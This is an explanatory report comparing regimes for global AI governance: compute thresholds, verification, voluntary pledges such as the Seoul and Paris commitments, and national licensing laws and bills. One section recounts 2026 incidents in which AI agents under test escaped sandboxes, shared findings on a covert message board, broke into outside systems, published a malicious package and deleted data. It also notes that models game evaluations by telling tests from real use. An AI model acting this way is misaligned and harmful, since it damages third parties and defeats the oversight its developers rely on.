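# Options for Global AI Governance: How Deadlines, Resources and Law Shape the Choice of Control Regime

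## What can be controlled, and how control regimes are judged

Global AI governance is the effort by governments, companies and international bodies to set rules for artificial intelligence that apply across borders. Most of the current debate concerns frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far, and the systems that may follow them. These later systems could include superintelligence, AI that far exceeds humans at essentially all intellectual tasks. The dangers under discussion range from AI helping with cyberattacks and biological weapons to humans losing control of the AI itself.

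A control regime is a set of rules on AI together with the bodies that make, check and enforce them. Few strong regimes exist. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an expert review of the evidence, reported that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. It also found that most risk management was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to make some of these practices legal requirements.

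### Where control can take hold

Rules can apply at five points in the life of an AI system. Governments can count the specialised chips used to train frontier models, or refuse to export them. They can regulate the training run, the weeks or months of computation in which a model learns from data. Officials can test the finished model, a very large file of numbers known as weights, before its release. Rules can also bind the developer as an organisation, for instance by requiring it to guard its weights and report accidents. Finally, rules can cover how customers use the model.

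Much confusion in public debate comes from treating different kinds of AI regulation as one. US state lawmakers introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, and the press described all of them as "AI legislation", although they dealt with matters as different as deepfakes and rogue AI. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) proposes sorting such laws by the harm they address, the considerations behind their design and the actor they target.

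Controlling chips and training runs means regulating few actors, but it is blunt, since the same chip can serve a hospital or a weapons programme. Controlling uses targets harm more directly but means regulating far more people. Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, can partly solve this problem. *Beyond Training* (2026), a review of ways to govern models in use, discusses the argument that these companies can keep records, check compliance and cut off customers who break the rules. The argument fails for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, because their users need no large cloud company. Monitoring every query a person sends to a model also intrudes on privacy much more than monitoring each training run.

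Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. A clean result from testing a finished model is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it used to be.

### Training compute, thresholds and verification

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). It is commonly estimated as 6 × N × D, where N is the number of adjustable values in the model (its parameters) and D is the number of word fragments in the training data. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 10 trillion word fragments would take about 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

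A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. According to *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025), policy has focused on thresholds of 10^25 FLOP in the European Union and 10^26 in the United States, so the model in the example would exceed the European threshold but not the American one. Compute thresholds are appealing partly because a developer can calculate the figure before training starts, and partly because very large runs are hard to hide. If one chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, a run of 10^26 FLOP occupies 25,000 such chips for nearly four months.

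In most proposals, crossing the threshold triggers closer scrutiny. The treaty outlined in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), for example, would require rigorous oversight of any development above the threshold, with audits of the model and of the developer's management and information security.

Compute is only a proxy for capability, though, and may be becoming a less accurate one. Developers increasingly improve models after the initial training, partly by letting them use more compute when answering, and a limit on training compute misses those gains. *Meek Models* argues on theoretical grounds that if each further increase in compute yields less improvement, the lead of the largest models over cheap ones shrinks with time, and a cap on the largest training runs no longer keeps powerful AI in few hands. The *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) put 98 statements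 to experts, who generally agreed that regulators need several types of threshold, each with its own purpose, but disagreed about what role training compute should play.

Verification means checking that another party is keeping an agreement. Limits on AI are harder to verify than limits on missiles, which inspectors can count, because anyone who holds an AI model's file can copy it, and a data centre training a forbidden model may look from outside much like one serving ordinary customers. Proposals for international control tend to assume technical solutions, such as meters built into chips, cryptographic proof that a training run obeyed the rules, and checks that reveal no trade secrets. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), none of these yet exists in a form fit for governance.

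A lack of verification can seriously weaken a treaty. The Biological Weapons Convention has no verification system, and *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a paper on failures of coordination, notes that the convention is less effective as a result. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) recounts that some writers on arms control would therefore limit only specific, well-defined capabilities that both sides want limited and can check, and would rely elsewhere on transparency and shared norms.

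### Why one country's rules may not be enough

National laws apply only within a country's borders, but model weights can be downloaded from abroad, chips can be traded or smuggled, and a cyberattack launched in one country can do damage in another. *The Tragedy of Productivity* adds that limits on compute also need other states' cooperation, and that no global authority can force states to comply.

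Competition makes control harder because a rival may overtake a state that slows its own developers, leaving the danger in place. How serious this problem is depends on what states want. If each would rather see everyone slow down than win a race, and races only for fear that others will, good verification may be enough to sustain an agreement. But if each would still prefer to race while others hold back, the agreement needs penalties as well as verification.

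National law still has uses. A government can directly bind frontier developers on its own soil, and one with a long lead can slow down for a while without losing it. Experts disagree about how long such leads will last. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a US think tank, asked some 350 foreign policy experts what they expect by 2035. Brandt and Segal report in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* that 46% thought the ability to build frontier AI would stay with a few actors, while 54% thought it would spread to dozens of states and other groups. An agreement among two or three governments might suffice if only a few actors can build frontier AI, but it would leave most of the danger untouched if the ability spreads that widely.

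### The incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the tests measured how well several models could exploit software flaws. OpenAI ran the models with reduced safeguards inside sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that should have kept them off the internet. The agents got out through an internal service for installing software. They also used that service as a message board to share what they had found, although they were supposed to work alone.

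The first message dates from 12 May, during an earlier training run. One team noticed such activity in late May, but the leaders who dealt with an outage of the service in early July did not know about the board. Their repairs accidentally wiped it, and by 8 July the agents had built another. Within days the agents were running code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and had taken a limited amount of private data. They then gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI's monitoring triggered an alert on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed an intrusion.

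No person had told the agents to attack anyone; they were looking for answers to the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks mentioned on the message board were among those 198. Many agents kept going after they had the answer because they misjudged how the test would score them, and the break-in gained them nothing.

Anthropic, another leading developer, followed on 30 July with *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which urged other laboratories to search their own records. By September it had found a fourth case, from January. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic explains that all four happened in tests built by the same outside partner. Claude, Anthropic's model, was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a faulty set-up had left the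 connection open. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security vendor's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, copied user data in bulk and deleted records.

Anthropic at first treated these incidents as operational failures because the models had said they were in a simulation. It later changed its mind. When its researchers altered the record of the Mythos 5 case to make it clearer that the internet was real, the model mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The company now attributes the behaviour to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue the task. It found no attempt at concealment,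 no coordination between agents and no goals beyond the assigned exercise. In a simulated repeat, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic's pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe.

In a separate case, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

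These failures matter for where to place controls because they arose in testing, and the main model involved at OpenAI was one the company never meant to release. A regime that examines models only when they go on sale would have missed it. Anthropic believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented its four incidents, which supports the argument that ordinary security rules for developers would have been enough. Both companies nevertheless drew a wider conclusion. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon, and says it will pace capabilities where safeguards need time to keep up. Anthropic supports a coordinated and verifiable approach to pacing frontier development.

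The OpenAI case led to new calls for curbs on AI, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company’s Systems by Mistake* (2026). By September, international lawyers had joined these calls. Koh and Walton argued in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* (2026) that the industry's own warnings make legal work between states urgent.

### Effectiveness and feasibility

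Effectiveness and feasibility help in comparing the possible responses. Effectiveness is how far a regime would reduce the danger it targets if governments adopted it and ran it as designed. Feasibility is how likely governments are to adopt it, build it and keep it working, given politics, technology, money and law.

President Trump's AI accord of autumn 2026 shows that a feasible control regime may not be effective. The accord is already in place, but it leaves AI companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight, as Wheeler points out in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026). The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) likewise concludes that the accord needs binding enforcement or federal oversight. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a regime that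 would address the danger more directly but be harder to achieve. It would stop dangerous advances while keeping today's safe applications, and the United States and China would have to lead it together despite not trusting each other.

Multiplying the two measures into a single score hides how much an option could achieve if its chances improved. Suppose a pledge would cut the danger by 5% and has a 90% chance of coming about, while a halt would cut it by 90% and has a 5% chance. Both score 4.5%, but the pledge can never cut the danger by more than 5%, while the odds of a halt could change suddenly. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) suggests that rapid progress towards global governance may become politically feasible only in a crisis, and more than 70% of the experts in the CFR survey named a serious AI accident as the most likely trigger for change.

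The measures also conflict with each other. Strict monitoring can make rules work better, but Schiff (2026), in *Future Trends in Global AI Governance*, observes that it is expensive, may slow innovation and can still fail to protect anyone. Lighter arrangements that draw on the companies' own expertise are easier to set up and may sometimes be enough.

Expert surveys offer limited evidence on how the options rate. The most relevant is *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026), from the research institute RAND. It used the Delphi method, in which participants answer the same questions over several rounds. In January and February 2025, 24 US-based experts rated 11 categories of legal and policy measures for desirability and feasibility. They were lukewarm about most of them and grew more sceptical about feasibility as the rounds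 went on. They judged voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks most promising, and mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors least promising. They also thought comprehensive federal action unlikely within five to ten years.

That ranking favours the mild options, but it should be read with some caution. Desirability is broader than effectiveness, so an expert may believe that mandatory audits would work and still dislike their cost. The panel was also small and American, and it answered more than a year before the incidents of summer 2026.

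Other surveys have covered related questions. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) surveyed 29 European experts in mid-2024 on the feasibility and desirability of options for the EU, including global cooperation. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated how severe the risks are and who should be responsible for them, but the paper left the effectiveness and feasibility of remedies to a future study. In the CFR survey, over 80% of respondents expected AI governance to stay fragmented, and only 5% expected domestic institutions to keep pace with AI. Respondents considered an agreement between the United States and China the most likely route to binding rules. The CFR results are forecasts of what governments will do, so they provide evidence about whether a regime is feasible but very little about whether it would work.

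Proposals for control are numerous, and many of them combine elements of others. Six regimes cover most of the ground:

- voluntary commitments and shared testing, which rest on promises that no court can enforce, such as the government declarations of 2026
- national licensing linked by common standards, under which each country forbids training or releasing certain models without prior official approval
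- control through AI chips, by restricting their sale or building limits into them
- a treaty with inspections
- one joint international project, one leading power, or mutual deterrence between rivals
- an agreed halt to AI development beyond a set limit

Four constraints bear on the choice among them: the time available, money and staff, the way decisions are made, and law.

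## Voluntary commitments and shared testing

The lightest of the six regimes relies on non-binding commitments. Companies promise to test their models and hold back the dangerous ones, and governments promise to help with the testing and pass on warnings.

### How the regime works

A company first publishes thresholds that describe the capabilities it would regard as dangerous. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels. OpenAI promises not to release a model that reaches "High" until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks, and a model that reaches "Critical" also needs safeguards during development. After setting its thresholds, a company tests each new model against them and lets outside evaluators, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, run their own tests. It shares the results, along with reports of serious incidents, so that governments and other developers can act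 on them.

A company that breaks a voluntary commitment risks little beyond its reputation, and the company itself decides how to apply its rules. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, but the company's leaders can override it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which outside experts grade AI companies twice a year, urges OpenAI to remove that power. The reviewers also found that the developer xAI had no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a release decision, which makes its thresholds nearly meaningless.

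### The Seoul commitments and the declarations of 2026

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an AI summit hosted by South Korea and the UK in May 2024, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a framework for evaluating and managing severe risks, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below the thresholds it had set. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 12 companies later published a policy. The list in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, includes Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

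Governments returned to the subject after the incidents of summer 2026. On 21 September a group of leaders issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The official list published that day by the President of the Republic of Finland had 22 names from 20 countries and the European Commission. The leaders want companies to accept mandatory testing before release, with independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. They ask governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to build on existing bodies, such as the UN's scientific panel and dialogue on AI, and to explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses a capability threshold.

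No company signed the Call, and none of the leaders promised to make testing mandatory in their own countries. The United States, China, the UK, France, Japan and India had not signed by 22 September, as Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*.

The Paris call for AI safety and security followed on 9 November, and this time companies signed as well. The first list, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), had six states, ten companies and four civil society groups. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), dated 10 November, lists nine states and nine companies. Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK had joined Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, and the Japanese developer Sakana AI was no longer listed. The remaining companies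 were Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia.

The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions, but the United States did not sign the Paris call. Neither did China, Google or Meta, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. Only three of the nine leading developers graded by the Future of Life Institute signed, and none of the Chinese ones did. The call therefore covers less of the frontier industry than the Seoul commitments did.

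The Paris signatories promised more detailed things than the Call had asked for:

- Policymakers, researchers and developers will build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and create a public repository for them.
- Developers will disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and will be able to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use.
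- Governments will offer whistleblowers confidential channels, and all sides will share timely information on serious cyber incidents and failures of control.

Several of these promises are hedged. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate", and only in ways consistent with existing practices. The signatories agreed to explore whether a mechanism for cooperating on incidents would help. They set no common limit on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration is too weak. The French and Dutch versions list verification among the areas needing urgent results, but the Canadian version does not.

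The shared testing would draw on the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which connects government institutes that evaluate AI. Results from two institutes are hard to compare unless they agree on methods, because an institute that gives a model better tools or more attempts tends to find more dangerous capabilities. The Paris signatories want the network to make methods and results more comparable and open them to countries in more regions. The governments that founded the network in 2024 included the United States but not China, so it offers a technical link to one of the powers missing from both declarations.

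Testing before release would have come too late for the incidents of summer 2026. The Paris commitment on shutdown fits these incidents better because it covers training and internal use, but a company has to notice a problem before it can shut a system down, and OpenAI noticed late. Prompt incident reports would probably have helped more, since Anthropic found its own cases only after OpenAI's came to light.

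### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI proposed that developers go beyond testing and agree on limits. In *People must remain in control of the future*, the company, its chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman argue that building smarter AI remains imperative, but that superintelligence needs limits on how capable it becomes relative to people. They reason that even a perfectly aligned system, one that wants what its makers want, could be so far beyond human understanding that nobody could control it.

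Constantin (2026) sets out two principles in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Limits can loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. A developer should have to show that it has sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold, and the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

OpenAI would measure capability partly by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested this a week earlier, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word fragment. If it gave the fragments that actually came next the probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ, then:

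perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n)

A model that always gives the correct fragment a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, as though it were guessing among eight equally likely options. A better model might have a perplexity of 4.

OpenAI calls this its "closest approximation of model IQ". It has an advantage over training compute because it measures what the training achieved, so it also registers gains from better methods. But it has serious weaknesses as a basis for rules. In *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, Faisal (2026) reports that Pachocki admits scores are hard to compare between laboratories and miss gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI also computed its published scores on its internal code, so outsiders cannot check them.

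The replies to OpenAI's proposal were mostly sceptical. Downes (2026), whose commentary *People must remain in control of the future* has the same title as OpenAI's post, called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, mocked the head of a leading AI company for wishing that someone would do something about the pace of AI. Constantin more usefully objects that OpenAI does not say where the first limit should be set, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that ignored the limit.

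Downes slightly overstates the case. A requirement to prove safeguards before crossing a threshold would be a real limit if somebody other than the developer judged the proof. But OpenAI has proposed only a type of limit, not a specific one, and a company could endorse the proposal without changing anything.

The same day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out principles for legislation alongside voluntary steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), these include evaluators with employee-like access inside companies and a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Altman and Brockman, by contrast, did not mention government involvement, Faisal notes.

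### How well companies kept earlier promises

The most careful study of compliance covers an earlier set of pledges, which companies made to the White House in 2023 and 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. They searched the public documents of all 16 signatories up to the end of 2024. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its documents showed it had done what it promised and 0 if not.

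The average score was 53%. OpenAI came top with 83%, and Apple, which had signed only in July 2024, came last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, took the top six places.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%. That commitment had three indicators, covering cybersecurity, detection of insider threats and restricted access, and the 16 companies together earned 8 of 48 possible points. Eleven earned none. This weakness is worrying because a thief who obtains the weights can remove the safeguards and ignore every other promise the developer made.

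These figures probably understate compliance. Wang and colleagues counted only what companies had disclosed, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security arrangements private. Some signatories hardly develop models, so the promise about model weights was a poor fit for them. The study also cannot show that the pledges caused the good behaviour it found, since companies might have tested their models anyway. Outsiders cannot determine the true level of compliance or the pledges' effect, because the White House created no mechanism to monitor them.

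The record on the Seoul commitments is similar. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, concluded that AI companies had fallen short of their promises. Two of the original signatories, Mistral and the Chinese developer Z.ai (then called Zhipu), had still not published a full framework when the Future of Life Institute reviewed them in 2026.

In that review, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. Anthropic received the best overall grade, a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company scored above D+ for existential safety, the category that covers plans for keeping control of highly advanced AI. The index measures safety practice in general, so a bad grade does not prove that a company broke a promise. The grades do suggest that signatures are a poor guide to conduct, since Mistral signed the Paris call and came last, while Google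 DeepMind came third although its parent company did not sign.

### Whether pledges survive competition

The regime's main attraction is speed. Three governments joined the Paris call within about a day, whereas a treaty can take years to enter into force. Pledges also cost little because they need no new agency. Rivals can sign them without trusting each other much, and American, Chinese, European and Korean companies all signed the Seoul commitments. These advantages help explain why RAND's expert panel rated voluntary safety standards among the most promising options.

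The most important promises are also the ones a company loses most by keeping. A company loses little by publishing a test report, but if it stops training a model, it bears the whole loss itself and may be overtaken by rivals, as may a state that slows its own developers.

Companies' behavior is roughly consistent with this argument. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if they approached a red line, and that some had made pausing conditional on what competitors do. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on verifiable terms.

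Still, some companies have slowed down without an agreement. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox. OpenAI says a pause in September came "at a real competitive cost". Anthropic has delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve security and alignment. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Some restraint is therefore possible despite competition, but these delays are short, and each company chose when to start and stop.

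If laboratories agreed to slow down together, each would avoid much of the competitive disadvantage of slowing down alone. At a staff meeting in September, Altman discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival laboratories but thought that consensus might be hard to reach, according to Siddiqui (2026) in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. Competition law may also restrict such agreements. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry should police itself. A limit that freezes everyone's position is most attractive to the leader, and Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it.

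Defenders of pledges can reply that pledges are mainly valuable as preparation for binding standards. Pledges let companies and evaluators try out tests before a legislature makes them compulsory. The companies that signed the White House commitments intended to follow them until regulation on the same issues came into force. OpenAI has helped found the Appia Foundation, which plans to turn international standards into practical assessments, according to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*.

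This reply is plausible, but the prospect of law also seems to have improved the pledges. The Future of Life Institute observed that five developers published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union approached. These frameworks still sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and a clear statement of who decides.

For a pledge to be a useful draft for a law, somebody must also be able to tell whether a company has kept it. Wang and colleagues recommend that each commitment name a specific goal and the evidence that would show the company had met it, and suggest that companies report on their progress after, for example, six months. The Paris signatories' plan to publish findings in a standard format partly follows this advice, but they set no date for publication.

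## National licensing linked by common standards

Licensing moves the decision to release a dangerous model from the company that built it to a national regulator. Common standards are supposed to stop developers from seeking out the laxest regulator.

### How a licence works

The rule applies to a developer once it crosses a threshold, usually an amount of training compute. The developer then submits evidence, such as results from tests for dangerous capabilities, a description of its safeguards and proof that it can protect the model's weights. The regulator can approve the model, approve it with conditions or refuse. A condition might require the developer to monitor certain uses or keep the model away from the open internet. A developer that breaks the conditions, or goes ahead without approval, faces fines and may lose its licence.

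Licensing differs from weaker rules in what happens if the regulator does nothing. Under licensing, a developer cannot release a model until the regulator approves it, just as a drug company cannot sell a new medicine without approval. Most existing AI laws let the developer sell the model unless the regulator finds grounds to intervene. When officials are slow or short of staff, licensing therefore makes the developer wait, while the weaker rules leave the public exposed to the risk.

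It also matters when the developer has to seek approval. Before training there is no model to test, so the regulator can judge only a plan: how much compute the developer will use, how it will guard the weights, what the new model is expected to be able to do, based on smaller ones, and what results would make the developer stop. Capability forecasts are rough, and a regulator relying on them will block some harmless runs and approve some dangerous ones. But approval before training can prevent a dangerous model from being built, and its conditions can apply from the first day of the run.

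Approval before release rests on better evidence because testers can examine the finished model, though models can increasingly detect when they are being tested. But approval may come after the model has already run inside the company for months, and it does not cover models that are never meant for release, such as the main one behind the Hugging Face break-in.

A law could require approval at both points, much as drug regulators authorise human trials before they consider approving a drug for sale. It could also require approval before the company's own staff start using the model.

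### Which laws license and which only require disclosure

Judged this way, few of the laws and bills under discussion in December 2026 are licensing laws.

| Law or bill | Status | What the developer must do before release | If the regulator does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks | Release goes ahead |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Publish a safety framework and a report on the model | Release goes ahead |
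| New York's RAISE Act | Enacted | Publish a safety framework | Release goes ahead |
| China's generative AI rules | In force | Pass a security assessment and complete a filing | Public launch has to wait |
| MONITOR Act (US) | Bill | Obtain approval | Release has to wait |
| SAFE AI Act (US) | Discussion draft | Undergo government tests and meet government standards | Depends on the standards and the final text |
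| FRONTIER Act (US) | Revised bill | Undergo independent evaluation | Release goes ahead |

The EU AI Act comes close to licensing but does not require developers to wait for permission. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", and the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting that threshold or learning that it will. The developer must also evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

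Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties, although the EU has postponed other parts of the Act. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order the developer to reduce a risk, and restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €30 billion could be fined up to €900 million. But officials have to notice a problem and build a case before they can use these powers.

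American state laws require less. California's governor vetoed a tougher bill, SB 1047, in 2024. According to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025), the controversy over SB 1047 helped push later state bills towards transparency and away from liability. SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and it places the most duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of any large developer's annual revenue and a negligible share for the leading laboratories.

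New York's RAISE Act is similar but allows only 72 hours for incident reports. Illinois has since followed, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. None requires a developer to obtain approval, but they turn some of the voluntary promises described above into legal duties. In California, for example, a large developer now breaks the law if it ignores its own published framework.

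China's rules on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, are the closest thing to a licensing system in force. They cover services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public. If a service could influence public opinion, the provider must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice, officials examine the results before a chatbot can launch. The tests deal largely with whether the model's answers break rules on political and other content, so a model could pass them and still be good at helping someone build a weapon. China has shown that a government can hold back a large number of AI products until officials have reviewed them, but it uses this power mainly to control content.

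### The three US bills

OpenAI openly advocated federal licensing of powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, but opinion in Washington then turned against regulation. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, revived the idea with a bill that would have required developers to take part in a government evaluation programme before using advanced models in commerce, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). Opinion shifted more sharply after Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, writes that the shift was most noticeable among Trump administration officials, who had spent months dismissing concerns about national security risks from AI.

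By early December three major bills were before Congress or in draft. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up an evaluation regime and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in what a developer must do when the government has not objected.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the only bill that Hashim and colleagues call a full licensing regime. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. Independent organisations, rather than government staff, would carry out the checks.

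The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies deploy them to customers or to their own staff. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that looked unacceptably dangerous. According to the announcement by the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the bill would also include civil penalties and set a minimum that states may exceed.

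The draft goes further than ordinary licensing because it would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, limit how fast companies' AI capabilities grow or the inputs they use in development. CAISI could also require meaningful human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues read as a power to ban fully automated AI research. A rule like this would apply during development, well before release.

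Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the mildest of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. The Foundation for American Innovation noted that the bill's July version already let the government suspend a model's development or deployment. This is an emergency power, and developers need no approval until an official uses it.

SAFE reaches further than MONITOR, even though MONITOR is closer to a pure licensing scheme. Requiring approval does little good if the regulator has no firm standard to apply, and MONITOR requires it only at release. SAFE's main defect is that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, although its emergency power to halt a model would apply almost immediately. No version of federal licensing is law, and SAFE has only one Republican sponsor, though neither of its rivals has any.

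### How national rules become international

A large market can impose its terms on foreign companies without a treaty. The EU AI Act applies to any developer, wherever it is based, that puts a model on the European market. California's leverage comes instead from being home to the headquarters of several leading developers. Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that how the state implements SB 53 will affect AI governance worldwide.

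Disclosure spreads this way more easily than licensing does. Once a company has published a safety framework for California, everyone can read it. CSIS sees signs of a consensus around such frameworks in state and international rules. Approval to release a model, by contrast, covers one market, so a developer refused in Europe can still sell in Asia.

Governments can also agree to recognise each other's approvals. A developer would then go through one set of tests instead of a separate set in each country, which gives companies a reason to support the system. Recognition works only if the tests are comparable, so the work of the international network of AI testing institutes would be useful here. But if a licence from any member is valid in all of them, developers will apply to the most lenient, so the group needs a way to expel a member whose regulator approves everything.

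*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes an international body that would set minimum standards and check whether each country's laws and enforcement meet them. The body would certify countries that do, and leave the licensing of companies to national regulators. Members would refuse to import AI, or goods made with AI, from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell them AI chips.

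The model is civil aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, sets safety standards and audits how well governments supervise their airlines, but it cannot ground anyone's planes. Powerful members enforce the standards. The United States, for example, bars airlines from starting new services to American airports if their home country's supervision falls short of the international standards. Most governments would rather improve their supervision than lose the routes.

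### A developer in an uncertified country

Suppose a developer trains a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP in a country that has no licensing law. The developer earns $2 billion a year from the model, 70% of it from customers in certified countries. The international body examines the country's laws, finds that no regulator there can refuse a model, and withholds certification.

Members now forbid their companies to buy access, and the developer loses $1.4 billion a year. Other exporters in the country lose sales too, because members will not accept software or designs made with the model. If members also stop selling chips to the country, the developer will struggle to train a successor.

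The developer can ask its government to pass a licensing law, or it can move to a certified country and apply for a licence there. If meeting the standards would cost it $200 million a year, either choice is much cheaper than losing its customers. The exporters will also lobby for the law. Because no foreign inspector has to enter the developer's offices, the scheme is easier for governments to accept than a treaty with inspections.

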